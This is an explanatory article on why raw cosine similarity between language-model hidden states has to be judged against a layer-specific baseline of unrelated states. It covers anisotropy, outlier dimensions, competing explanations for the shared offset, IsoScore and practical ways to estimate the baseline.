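# Judging similarity between neural network representations against the baseline cosine of unrelated states

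## Why a cosine of 0.95 can mean that two states are unrelated

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, on a scale from -1 to 1. A neural network turns its inputs into vectors, called states, and researchers often compare two states to find out whether the network treats two inputs alike. In many language models, a cosine of 0.95 is no evidence that it does, because two states picked at random from the same layer, for unrelated texts, score about as high. The average score of such unrelated states is the *baseline cosine*, and a raw score means little without it.

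### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. After "so long and thanks for", a good model gives "all" a high probability and "of" a low one. Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens are whole words, but words in other languages are split more. For example, a 12-word German title in the textbook becomes 27 tokens.

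Inside the model each token becomes a vector, a list of d numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, d is 4,096. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a contribution, partly from the token's own vector and partly from the vectors of other tokens, and adds it to what is already there:

x_(i+1) = x_i + c_i

Here x_i is the token's vector as it enters layer i, and c_i is what the layer adds. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. The vector for one token at one layer is a *hidden state*. A text of 500 tokens in a model with 32 layers produces 16,000 hidden states, not counting the input vectors.

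A language model gives a word a different hidden state in every sentence because its layers mix in information from the surrounding text. Older systems such as word2vec stored one vector per word, so "bank" had the same vector whether it meant a lender or a riverside. *Masked Language Models*, another chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, describes the usual way to compare two occurrences of a word in a language model, which is to take the cosine between their vectors.

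### How to compute a cosine

The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates.

The vectors a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3) have a dot product of 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Both have length 5, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. If b were (4, -3), the dot product would be 12 - 12 = 0, and the vectors would be at a right angle. If b were (-3, -4), the cosine would be -1. Cosine depends only on direction, so doubling b from (4, 3) to (8, 6) leaves it at 0.96, because the dot product and the length of b both double. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, and 0.99 to about 8 degrees.

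### Why zero looks like the natural reference

In two dimensions, a cosine of 0.96 is not very surprising, because two arrows drawn at random on a sheet of paper will have a cosine at least that high about one time in eleven. In thousands of dimensions, it is far less likely. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows why in a few lines of algebra, for two independent vectors u and v for which every direction is equally likely.

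When both vectors are scaled to length 1, their cosine is the sum of d products, u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 + … + u_dv_d. Each coordinate is as likely to be positive as negative, so every product averages zero, and so does the sum. The squared coordinates of each vector add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d. A product u_jv_j therefore has an average square of 1/d × 1/d = 1/d². The cross terms between different coordinates average zero, so the variance of the cosine is the sum of d terms of size 1/d², which is 1/d, and the standard deviation is 1/√d.

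For d = 4,096, the standard deviation of the cosine between two random directions is 1/64, or about 0.016. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a study of search models, gives the full distribution, in which the probability density of a cosine z is proportional to (1 - z²)^((d-3)/2). When d = 3, the exponent is zero and every cosine from -1 to 1 is equally likely. When d is in the thousands, the distribution is very close to a normal distribution concentrated near zero, and more than 99.7% of random pairs fall within three standard deviations, which at d = 4,096 is between -0.047 and 0.047. A cosine of 0.1 would be about six standard deviations from zero, and 0.95 would be about 60.

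If hidden states behaved like random directions, a cosine of zero would mean "unrelated", and almost any visible departure from zero would be meaningful. Patrawala and colleagues tried this baseline and then checked it against real vectors. To test whether each layer partly undoes what the layer before it wrote, they counted a cosine below -0.1 between the contributions of neighbouring layers as a case of undoing. Against random directions, -0.1 is six standard deviations from zero. But when they compared the contributions of neighbouring layers at *different* tokens of Llama 3.1 8B, the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.033, twice what the formula predicts, so -0.1 is only about three standard deviations out. The contributions use the 4,096 dimensions unevenly, and in the layers concerned about 500 to 800 directions account for 80% of their variance.

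In that case the mean cosine was -0.004, which is at least close to the zero that theory predicts. But those vectors were the contributions that single layers add. Hidden states are the running totals of these contributions, and their mean cosine also shifts, usually far from zero.

### What unrelated states score in practice

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports the average cosine between 5,000 random pairs of hidden states at each layer of 21 language models. The models have between 125 million and 14 billion parameters and were given sentences in ten languages. The table shows the averages for six of the models, each at the layer where its languages overlap most, next to the standard deviation that the random-direction formula predicts.

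| Model | Dimensions (d) | 1/√d | Average cosine of random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 1,024 | 0.031 | 0.86 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 2,048 | 0.022 | 0.90 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.95 |
| OPT-6.7B | 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.99 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2,048 | 0.022 | 0.99 |

In BLOOM-7.1B, 0.95 is the average cosine of a random pair of states. The average is higher in Qwen3-8B, so a pair that scores 0.95 there is less alike than an average random pair. The average rose above 0.85 in the middle layers of all 21 models, although in XGLM-4.5B it also dipped to 0.57 partway through. In four of the five model families, the average climbs quickly after the input, plateaus for many layers, and drops sharply in the last two.

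This is called *anisotropy*. The states are spread unevenly over the possible directions, mainly because they all share a large offset from the origin. Writers often describe them as lying in a narrow cone.

The baseline is well below 1 in some models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last hidden states of different prompts and found an average cosine of about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model, and about 0.8 in a Pythia model. These averages changed little from layer to layer. A cosine of 0.5 would therefore be well above the baseline in the Llama and Mistral models but well below it in the Pythia model.

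The baseline also depends on which vectors one takes from a model. *Lost in State Space* (2026) tested Mamba, a type of language model that carries a running state through the text and updates it at every token. It compared ten sentences on unrelated subjects, including cats, quantum mechanics, stock markets and pizza. Mamba's final states for these sentences had an average cosine of 0.9999, with a standard deviation of 0.000044. For example, the vector for "The cat sat on the mat" starts -0.0024, 0.0045, -0.0032, and the one for "Quantum entanglement defies classical intuition" starts -0.0024, 0.0045, -0.0033. Averaging Mamba's outputs over the tokens of each sentence instead gave a mean cosine of 0.453, with a standard deviation of 0.328.

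### Ethayarajh's study of 2019

The practice of comparing a cosine with the cosine between random words comes from *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019), a study of how much a word's vector changes with its context. A model might keep roughly one vector for each sense of "mouse", one for the rodent and one for the computer device, or it might produce a new vector for every sentence, without relying on a small set of senses.

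The study covered three then-recent models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. ELMo has two hidden layers, which come from recurrent networks that run over the sentence in both directions. BERT, in its base version, is a 12-layer transformer that uses the context on both sides of a word. The version of GPT-2 studied also has 12 layers, but it uses only the words that come before. Ethayarajh counted each model's input layer as layer 0. The text came from the SemEval Semantic Textual Similarity tasks of 2012 to 2016, a series of competitions in judging how close two sentences are in meaning. These datasets were suitable because the same words appear in them in different contexts. For example, "dog" occurs both in a sentence about a panda dog running along a road and in one about a dog with bacon on its back. Ethayarajh excluded words with fewer than five distinct contexts.

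Ethayarajh defined three measures, each of which has its own value at every layer. The first, *self-similarity*, is the average cosine between all pairs of occurrences of one word. For a word w with n occurrences, whose states at the layer are h_1 to h_n,

SelfSim(w) = 1/(n² - n) × Σ cos(h_j, h_k), summed over all j ≠ k.

A value of 1 means that the model gives the word the same vector everywhere. The lower the value, the more the context matters.

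*Intra-sentence similarity* is the average cosine between the state of each word in a sentence and the mean of all the word states in that sentence. For "A panda dog runs", the example in the Stanford AI Lab blog post on the paper, one averages the four word vectors, then takes the cosine of each with that mean and averages the four results. The measure helps distinguish two ways context could affect the states. If a model just pulls the words of a sentence towards each other, self-similarity will be low and intra-sentence similarity high. If it gives each word a vector specific to the context but still distinct from those of its neighbours, both will be low.

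The last measure, *maximum explainable variance*, shows how well one fixed vector could represent all the occurrences of a word. It is computed from the singular values σ_1, σ_2, ... of a matrix whose columns are the word's n states. These values give the amount of variation along each of a set of perpendicular directions, largest first. The measure is σ_1² divided by the sum of all the σ_i². It equals 1 if a single direction accounts for all the variation, and approaches 0 if no single direction accounts for much of it.

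People still cite the paper for its next step, which is to compare self-similarity with the average cosine between random words. Suppose the self-similarity of "dog" at some layer is 0.95. If the states at that layer point evenly in all directions, 0.95 is very high, and the model is hardly adapting "dog" to its context. But if two random words at that layer have an average cosine of 0.99, two occurrences of "dog" are on average less alike than two random words, and the model is adapting "dog" to its context a great deal.

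To take this into account, Ethayarajh drew 1,000 word occurrences uniformly at random, computed the average cosine between them, and subtracted it from the raw score:

Baseline(layer) = average of cos(x, y) over random word occurrences x and y

SelfSim*(w) = SelfSim(w) - Baseline(layer)

Each layer of each model has its own baseline, and intra-sentence similarity uses the same one. For maximum explainable variance, the baseline is the share of variance that one direction explains in the representations of randomly chosen words.

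The baselines were far from zero in every layer except ELMo's input layer, which builds its vectors from a word's characters and ignores context. In GPT-2, the average cosine between random words was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. BERT and ELMo also generally had higher baselines in their upper layers, although BERT's next-to-last layer was much more anisotropic than its last. Ethayarajh inferred that anisotropy is inherent in adapting words to their context, or at least a by-product of it.

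With the baselines subtracted, self-similarity fell from the lower layers to the upper ones in all three models. It fell furthest in GPT-2, where the last layer appeared almost entirely context-specific, although subtracting a baseline close to 1 can hardly give any other result. The words "the", "of" and "to" were among those with the lowest self-similarity. They have few senses, so Ethayarajh concluded that the variation comes more from the variety of contexts a word appears in than from the number of meanings it has.

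The scores for words in the same sentence, averaged over 500 random sentences, differed among the three models. In ELMo, words in the same sentence grew more alike in the upper layers. In BERT they grew less alike, but stayed more alike than random words. In GPT-2 the adjusted score was close to zero in most layers, so Ethayarajh concluded that two words in the same sentence are no more similar than two random words. This result depended most on the baseline, because the raw scores in GPT-2's middle layers were roughly equal to the baseline of 0.6. Anyone who measured them from zero would have concluded that GPT-2 makes words in the same sentence more alike.

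A single direction also explained little of the variance in a word's states. With the baseline subtracted, which is the share that one direction explains among random words, the average was at most 5% in every layer of every model. For ELMo and BERT, the raw figures were already below 5%. For GPT-2, the raw figure was around 30% in layers 2 to 11, but the baseline was similar, so the subtraction removed nearly all of it. For many words, the raw figure was even below the baseline. Ethayarajh took this as evidence that the models don't pick from a fixed set of vectors, one for each sense of a word.

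These results date from 2019 and cover models that are now very old, none with more than 12 hidden layers, but the correction is still in use. *Masked Language Models* follows Ethayarajh in defining a model's anisotropy as the expected cosine between any two words in a corpus. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), which compares mixed-language questions with single-language versions, subtracts a baseline specific to the model and layer before comparing scores. It estimates that baseline from pairs of unrelated questions, and the average is above 0.90 for several Qwen models.

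## Why unrelated states point the same way

Two unrelated states have a high cosine similarity because they share a large component. If every state at a layer is a long fixed vector plus a shorter part that depends on the input, any two states will point roughly along the fixed vector, whatever texts they came from.

### A mean vector plus noise

The simplest model writes each hidden state as

h = μ + e

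Here μ is the mean vector, the average of all the states at the layer, and e is the state's deviation from it. Suppose that the deviations of unrelated states are independent and average zero, and let v be their total variance, which is the average squared length of e. The dot product of two unrelated states is

h_1 · h_2 = ‖μ‖² + μ · e_1 + μ · e_2 + e_1 · e_2

The last three terms average zero, which leaves ‖μ‖². The squared length of a single state is ‖μ‖² + 2μ · e + ‖e‖², and it averages ‖μ‖² + v. A cosine divides the dot product by two such lengths, so the baseline cosine is

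b ≈ ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + v)

The formula is approximate because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. It works well when the deviations are spread over many directions. For example, with d coordinates of equal variance, e_1 · e_2 has a standard deviation of only v/√d.

The baseline is thus the mean vector's share of the average squared length. If r is the ratio of √v, the typical distance of a state from the centre of the cloud, to the length of the mean vector, then b ≈ 1/(1 + r²). The baseline is 0.5 when that distance equals the mean vector's length. A baseline of 0.95, as in BLOOM-7.1B, corresponds to r = 0.23, and a baseline of 0.99 to r = 0.10.

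In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) averaged, at each layer, the states of each of the 1,000 most frequent vocabulary entries in a sample of web text, and measured how far these averages lie from their common centre. In GPT-2, the typical distance is about 0.8 times the centre's distance from the origin in the early and middle layers and 0.3 times in the last, which implies baseline cosines of about 0.61 and 0.92.

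These are averages for word types, not single tokens. Averaging removes the differences between occurrences of the same word, so v is too small and the implied baseline too high. The table compares the implied values with the average cosines of random pairs of single tokens in GPT-2, as reported in *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021).

| GPT-2 layer | Length of the centre | Typical distance from it | Implied baseline | Measured average cosine |
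|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 2.4 | 2.7 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 34.8 | 26.6 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 54.1 | 44.1 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 67.0 | 53.7 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| 11 | 166.3 | 78.6 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 379.1 | 114.8 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The two studies used different texts and software, so their values can match only roughly. The implied value is close at layers 1 and 12 and too high in between, which is the expected direction of error. Ethayarajh's figure for layers 2 to 8, about 0.6, is closer to the implied one. Both columns rise steeply at the end. From layer 1 to layer 12, the centre becomes eleven times as long, but the typical distance from it only about quadruples.

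Gemma-2 2B, a Google model from 2024, starts out very differently. At its input, the word averages lie three times as far from their centre as the centre is from the origin, which implies a baseline cosine of only 0.10. The implied baseline rises to between 0.64 and 0.73 in the second half of the network.

### One coordinate can supply almost the whole cosine

A long mean vector can have moderate values in all its coordinates or enormous values in a few. To find out which, Timkey and van Schijndel split the cosine into its parts. The cosine of u and v is a sum with one term per coordinate, so coordinate i contributes

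u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A coordinate's contribution to the baseline is its term in the cosine, averaged over random pairs, and these contributions add up exactly to the baseline. They have been measured on 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia in BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet, using versions with 768 coordinates and 12 layers. If all the coordinates contributed equally, each would supply 0.13% of the total.

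In layer 11 of XLNet, one of the 768 coordinates supplied 99.6% of the average cosine of 0.981. In the last layer of GPT-2, three coordinates supplied 97% of the average. The older systems Word2Vec and GloVe had low average cosines (0.13 and 0.10), and no single coordinate supplied more than 3% of the average in Word2Vec or 10% in GloVe.

Coordinates like these are *outlier dimensions*. Timkey and van Schijndel call them rogue dimensions, and in some later papers they are called massive activations. In XLNet's last layer, the top coordinate averages 180, while the others average -0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

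Removing five coordinates brought the average cosine down to 0.25 or less in every layer of all four models. Two occurrences of the same word were then clearly more alike than two random tokens in every layer, whereas with all coordinates included they had seemed no more alike in the upper layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Ethayarajh's finding that GPT-2's last layer is almost entirely context-specific therefore depended on a few coordinates.

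Newer models have outlier dimensions too. Adler and colleagues counted the coordinates whose typical size is more than 15 times the median in at least one layer. They found 14 out of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, 25 out of 2,304 in Gemma-2 2B and 53 out of 5,120 in Qwen-3-14B.

The offset can also arise without outlier dimensions. Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, studied averaged sentence vectors. In layer 8 of the multilingual model XLM-R, one coordinate supplied 0.77 of a baseline of 0.92. But they point out that a baseline can also be high without an outlier coordinate, if the vectors have much larger components along a few directions that combine many coordinates than along the rest. Rotating all the vectors together would spread one huge coordinate over many moderate ones and leave every cosine unchanged.

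### Constant and variable coordinates

A large coordinate can affect cosines in two ways, depending on whether it varies between tokens. Suppose states have 100 ordinary coordinates, each with mean zero and variance 1, plus one large coordinate.

If the large coordinate is 30 for every token, it adds 900 to every dot product and every squared length. The ordinary coordinates add about 100 to each squared length, so unrelated states have a cosine of about 900/1,000 = 0.90. If the ordinary coordinates of a related pair have a cosine of 0.5, the pair's full cosine is 950/1,000 = 0.95. The large coordinate squeezes the cosines into a narrow range near 1, but the related pair's is still higher.

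If the large coordinate is instead 30 for half the tokens and -30 for the other half, two unrelated states score about 0.90 when their signs match and -0.90 when they don't, so the baseline averages zero. The related pair scores 0.95 or -0.85, depending on whether its signs match. The cosine now depends mostly on the signs, but someone looking only at the average of zero would see no problem.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested how closely real models resemble the second case. They computed cosines for the same token pairs with and without the coordinates that contribute most to the average cosine, then reported r², the squared correlation between the two sets of cosines. An r² near 1 means that the remaining coordinates largely determine which pairs look alike, while a value near 0 means that the removed ones did.

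| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | r² without the top one | r² without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.028 | 0.024 |
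| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 0.987 | 0.954 |

In layer 11 of BERT and layer 12 of XLNet, a single coordinate almost completely determines which pairs look alike. In GPT-2's last layer, the top coordinate accounts for three quarters of the average cosine, but scores computed with and without it still have an r² of 0.819, so it acts more like a constant. Subtracting a baseline removes a constant coordinate's effect on the average. It doesn't correct for one that varies, because subtracting the same number from every score leaves the order of the pairs unchanged.

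The values of these coordinates often reflect simple features of the token. In all four models, they depend strongly on whether the token is a full stop, whether it comes first in the text, or both. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the first tokens of two texts have an average cosine above 0.99, whatever the words are.

### Outlier dimensions and the model's predictions

If the model's predictions depended mainly on the same few coordinates, a cosine dominated by them would still be a fair measure of what affects its output. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measuring how much the predicted word probabilities changed. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart, and averaged it over 10,000 predictions.

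In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominate the cosine barely changed the predictions. The mismatch between their share of the cosine and their effect on predictions was milder in BERT. Outlier dimensions often had more effect than ordinary ones, but far less than their share of the cosine would suggest.

They are still useful to the model. According to Hämmerl and colleagues, Kovaleva and colleagues found in *BERT Busters* (2021) that setting a few outlier weights to zero after fine-tuning significantly lowered BERT's task performance.

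Highly variable coordinates can also carry information about words. Adler and colleagues measured how much of the variance between states comes from which word a token is. In GPT-2's input, word identity accounts for 40% of the raw variance and 90% when every coordinate counts equally, so the largest coordinates there mostly hide word identity. The pattern reverses in an early layer of Gemma-2, where the figures are 52% and 32%, respectively. Researchers therefore need to check in each model whether a large coordinate is noise, including when they rescale the coordinates.

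### What causes the offset

Researchers disagree about where the mean vector comes from. The oldest explanation concerns rare words. For each vocabulary entry i, a language model has an output vector w_i, and after the last layer it scores the entry by the dot product w_i · h. It then turns the scores into probabilities p_i. After a training example whose true next token is t, plain gradient descent with step size δ makes these changes:

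w_t moves by +δ(1 - p_t)h

w_i moves by -δp_i h, for every other entry i

Each training step moves the true token's output vector towards the state and all the others away from it. A rare token is almost never the true one, so training almost always pushes its vector away. If the states already share a direction, the rare tokens' vectors all drift the opposite way. Biś and colleagues, in *Too Much in Common* (2021), call this the common enemy effect. Many models use the same vectors for input and output, so the drift also affects the first layer's input.

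Gao and colleagues had made the underlying argument in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (2019). It requires all the final states to lie on one side of a plane through the origin, and the normalisation step at the end of most models of that time almost guarantees this. The step shifts and rescales each state so that its coordinates z_i sum to zero, then multiplies each by a learned factor g_i and adds a learned constant s_i. The result, y_i = g_i z_i + s_i, satisfies

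Σ y_i / g_i = Σ z_i + Σ s_i / g_i = Σ s_i / g_i

The right-hand side is the same for every token, so unless it is zero, all the final states have the same non-zero component along one direction.

Some evidence fits an explanation based on frequency. In the last layer of multilingual BERT, Hämmerl and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.49 between English sentences and 0.69 between Swahili sentences. The average tended to be higher for languages with less training data.

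*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) attributes the shift to the training algorithm. Under plain gradient descent, the changes listed above add up to zero over the whole vocabulary because the probabilities sum to 1, so the mean of the vectors stays fixed even though individual vectors may move. Most language models are instead trained with Adam, which divides each step by a running measure of the size of past gradients. That measure differs between tokens, so the changes need not cancel. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) agrees that this is the root cause of the shift. However, both papers are about the output vectors of tokens, and an offset there doesn't by itself explain one in the middle layers.

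In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) looked for the offset in models where rare words cannot be the cause. Models that read and predict single characters or bytes had high average cosines in at least one layer, often higher than models that predict words. In the speech models tested, every layer averaged at least 0.2. Among image models, several transformers had high averages, but two had low ones, and most networks built on convolutions instead of attention were close to zero. These results are also evidence against explanations that rely on language alone, such as the one in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026), which derives part of the anisotropy from the way models encode syntax.

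Godey and colleagues attribute the shared direction to self-attention, the step in which a token takes in information from other tokens. The model computes a query vector for the token and a key vector for every token it can draw on. The larger the dot product of query and key, the more weight the other token gets. When Godey and colleagues added a growing common vector to the inputs of an untrained transformer layer, the weights became more concentrated on a few tokens. In checkpoints from the training of BERT models, the average query and the average key moved into parallel or opposite directions while attention became more concentrated. They suggest that training favours concentrated attention and that a common vector is a way to get it. They describe this as a correlation and don't prove that attention needs a common vector to become concentrated.

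They also found no significant correlation, across the layers of GPT-2, between the length of the mean vector and the average cosine. The formula for b helps explain this, because b depends on the mean vector's length *relative* to the spread. Between layers 1 and 8 of GPT-2, the mean vector nearly doubles in length while the measured average cosine falls from 0.63 to 0.46.

A high baseline cosine does not require self-attention. Mamba has none, yet its final states for unrelated sentences are almost parallel. *Lost in State Space* tentatively attributes this to the structure of Mamba's weights.

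Self-attention does not make a high baseline inevitable at the output either. *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) examined Pythia, a family of models with ordinary attention, the usual training objective and a final normalisation step. In the 6.9-billion-parameter version, the average cosine between final states was 0.14, although another study of a Pythia model, mentioned above, found 0.8. The two smallest versions, however, ended up with a strong offset. In the 70-million-parameter version, it appeared rather suddenly in the middle third of training, whereas we would expect a steady drift from the argument about rare words.

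The larger Pythia models learned small constants s_i relative to the factors g_i, which keeps the shared component small. Machina and Mercer suspect this has to do with Pythia's separate input and output vectors. But GPT-NeoX-20B also has separate vectors and a similar design, and it was clearly less isotropic. Nobody had trained two models that differed only in whether these vectors were separate.

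The counterexample is also limited to the end of the network. In the 6.9-billion-parameter version, the average cosine was high in the middle layers and dropped sharply only in the last layer. Rare words and Adam may well explain much of the offset in output vectors, and attention may explain some of the offset inside the network, but no single cause fits all the cases. Researchers therefore have to measure a baseline because they cannot work it out from a model's design.

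### The average cosine and the shape of the cloud

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) object in *IsoScore* to using the average cosine as a measure of isotropy at all. In statistics, a cloud of points is isotropic if it has the same variance in every direction. Moving the whole cloud away from the origin doesn't change these variances, but it does change the average cosine, which depends mainly on where the cloud is relative to the origin.

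One test used a perfectly round cloud in ten dimensions, where every coordinate has mean m and variance 1. The formula for b then gives m²/(m² + 1). Changing m moves the cloud without changing its shape, but the baseline rises from zero at m = 0 to 0.90 at m = 3 and 0.998 at m = 20, the largest value tested.

An identity that Machina and Mercer use to speed up their computations makes the same point. If û_1 to û_n are the states scaled to length 1, their average pairwise cosine is

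(‖û_1 + … + û_n‖² - n) / (n² - n)

For large n, this is simply the squared length of the average scaled state. Nothing else about the cloud enters into it.

IsoScore, the alternative that Rudman and colleagues propose, uses only the variances λ_1 to λ_d of the cloud along its principal axes, which are perpendicular directions chosen so that the first captures as much variance as possible, the next as much as possible of the remainder, and so on. Their procedure has seven steps, but the algebra reduces to two short formulas:

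k = (λ_1 + … + λ_d)² / (λ_1² + … + λ_d²)

IsoScore = (k - 1) / (d - 1)

Here k is the effective number of directions in which the cloud varies. It equals d if all the variances are equal and 1 if only one is non-zero. In two dimensions with variances 3 and 1, k is 16/10, or 1.6.

The examples with one large coordinate show how far the measures can diverge. When that coordinate is always 30, the baseline cosine is 0.90, but k is 100 out of 101 and the IsoScore is 0.99. When it is either 30 or -30, the baseline cosine is zero, but k is 1.23 and the IsoScore is 0.002.

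IsoScore was below 0.18 in every layer of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT, so the states are spread very unevenly across directions as well as offset from the origin. But IsoScore did not fall noticeably from the lower to the upper layers, so a rising average cosine is not evidence that the spread becomes more uneven with depth.

*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) showed that the difference matters in practice. Earlier work had tried to make models more isotropic by adding the average cosine to the training loss. When Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned BERT and two related models this way, the mean vector moved to the origin, mostly through a change in a single coordinate. But a version of IsoScore adapted to small samples was still between 0.004 and 0.007, so the training had shifted the states without spreading them more evenly across directions.

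They then trained the models to raise or lower that score directly. Lowering it improved results on most of nine language tasks, by at most about 1.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning, and raising it tended to hurt. Because the gains are small and one model lost about a point on one task, the evidence that an uneven cloud does no harm is stronger than the evidence that it helps. Some recent work, including *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026), reports both the average cosine and IsoScore, treating them as measures of different things.

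The objection doesn't affect the use of the average cosine as a baseline, because the baseline should be the typical score of an unrelated pair, including the offset. The shape of the cloud matters because it determines how widely the scores of unrelated pairs scatter. In the mean-plus-noise model, the term e_1 · e_2 has a standard deviation of exactly v/√k. For a cloud centred on the origin, the cosines of unrelated pairs therefore have a standard deviation of about 1/√k, compared with 1/√d for random directions. Patrawala and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.033 for layer contributions in Llama 3.1 8B, where the mean was close to zero. This corresponds to about 900 effective directions out of 4,096.

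## Estimating the baseline

Estimating a baseline cosine takes a sample of inputs and a few lines of code. Most errors come from the choice of sample.

### The procedure

1. Fix the model, the layer and the extraction point. A layer number alone is not enough, because one can read the running total after the layer or only the contribution of one of its parts. In GPT-2 models, *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) reports lower average cosines for the contributions of the attention step than for the running totals. At the end of the network, the state before the final normalisation also differs from the state after it.
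2. Sample inputs that are unrelated in the sense the claim requires, and that otherwise resemble the inputs under study in language, format and length.
3. Process the sample exactly like the states under study. If the study averages over the tokens of a question and leaves out the prompt template, the baseline must do the same.
4. Compute the cosines between pairs of states, leaving out the cosine of each state with itself, which is always 1.
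5. Report the mean, the standard deviation, and the number of states and pairs for every layer.

Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, estimated the baseline for three models trained on program code. They averaged the token states of each program and drew 10,000 random pairs of programs per layer. In CodeLlama, the baseline ranged from 0.74 to 0.97 across layers, so a baseline from one layer can be badly wrong for another.

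A trend across layers can reverse when each layer is measured against its own baseline. *TextNCA* (2026) describes an experimental language model that updates its states in repeated steps. In one 15-token prompt, the cosine between the states for "Paris" and "France" rises from 0.48 at the input to 0.57 at the final step. But the median cosine of arbitrary token pairs in the prompt rises from 0.22 to 0.43, so the pair's excess over the baseline falls from 0.26 to 0.14.

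### Averaging all pairs at once

A sample of 10,000 states contains about 50 million pairs. The identity from Machina and Mercer mentioned above gives their exact average without computing any of them. Scale each state to length 1, call the results û_1 to û_n, and let ū be their average. The sum of the scaled states is nū, and its squared length is the sum of all n² dot products:

n²‖ū‖² = Σ_i Σ_j û_i · û_j

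Of these products, n pair a state with itself and equal 1. The other n² - n are the cosines between different states, with each pair counted twice. Therefore

mean pairwise cosine = (n²‖ū‖² - n) / (n² - n) = (n‖ū‖² - 1) / (n - 1)

For 1,000 states with ‖ū‖ = 0.7, this gives (490 - 1)/999, or 0.49. Using ‖ū‖² alone gives almost the same result here, but not in small samples. Ten states at right angles to each other have ‖ū‖² = 0.1 even though all their cosines are zero, and the formula correctly gives (1 - 1)/9 = 0. Neuroscientists use the same correction when measuring how consistently a neuron fires at one point in a rhythm, because the uncorrected figure is too high when there are few spikes (as in *Striatal cholinergic interneuron membrane voltage tracks locomotor rhythms in mice*).

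The amount of computation grows with n instead of n², so Machina and Mercer could use 425 million sentences. They computed partial sums of a million tokens each, then added those in pairs to limit rounding errors.

A similar shortcut works when the two states in each pair come from different groups. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) uses 2,000 sentences with their translations, and estimates a baseline from 100,000 cosines by comparing each Finnish sentence with 50 random English ones. The average over all four million Finnish-English pairs equals the dot product of the two groups' average scaled states. This average includes the 2,000 true translations, but they are only 0.05% of the pairs.

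Diera and colleagues also report a second statistic, the length of the mean vector divided by the average length of the states:

ratio = ‖average of h_i‖ / average of ‖h_i‖

If all states have the same length, this ratio equals ‖ū‖, and its square is approximately the baseline cosine b. The table compares the two for the three code models, giving the lowest and highest values across layers.

| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Ratio | Ratio squared |
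|---|---|---|---|
| StarEncoder | 0.94–0.98 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.94–0.98 |
| CodeLlama | 0.74–0.97 | 0.85–0.99 | 0.72–0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.84–0.95 | 0.92–0.97 | 0.85–0.94 |

The ends of the ranges agree to within 0.02. The approximation fails when a few states are much longer than the rest, because those states dominate the mean vector. For example, if 99 states have length 1, one has length 1,000, and all are at right angles to each other, their average cosine is zero, but the ratio is 0.91 and its square is 0.83. Scaling the states to length 1 first avoids this problem.

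Both shortcuts give only the mean. To find the standard deviation, one still has to compute a sample of individual cosines.

### What "unrelated" can mean

Two states from different texts may still share a word, a position, a language or a prompt format. Each of these can raise their cosine, so the baseline pairs should share everything except what the claim is about.

| Pairs in the baseline | What a score above the baseline supports |
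|---|---|
| Random tokens from random texts | The two states are more alike than arbitrary states of that layer |
| The same token, at the same position, in different texts | The similarity goes beyond the token and its position |
| The same prompt template with different content | The content contributes to the similarity |
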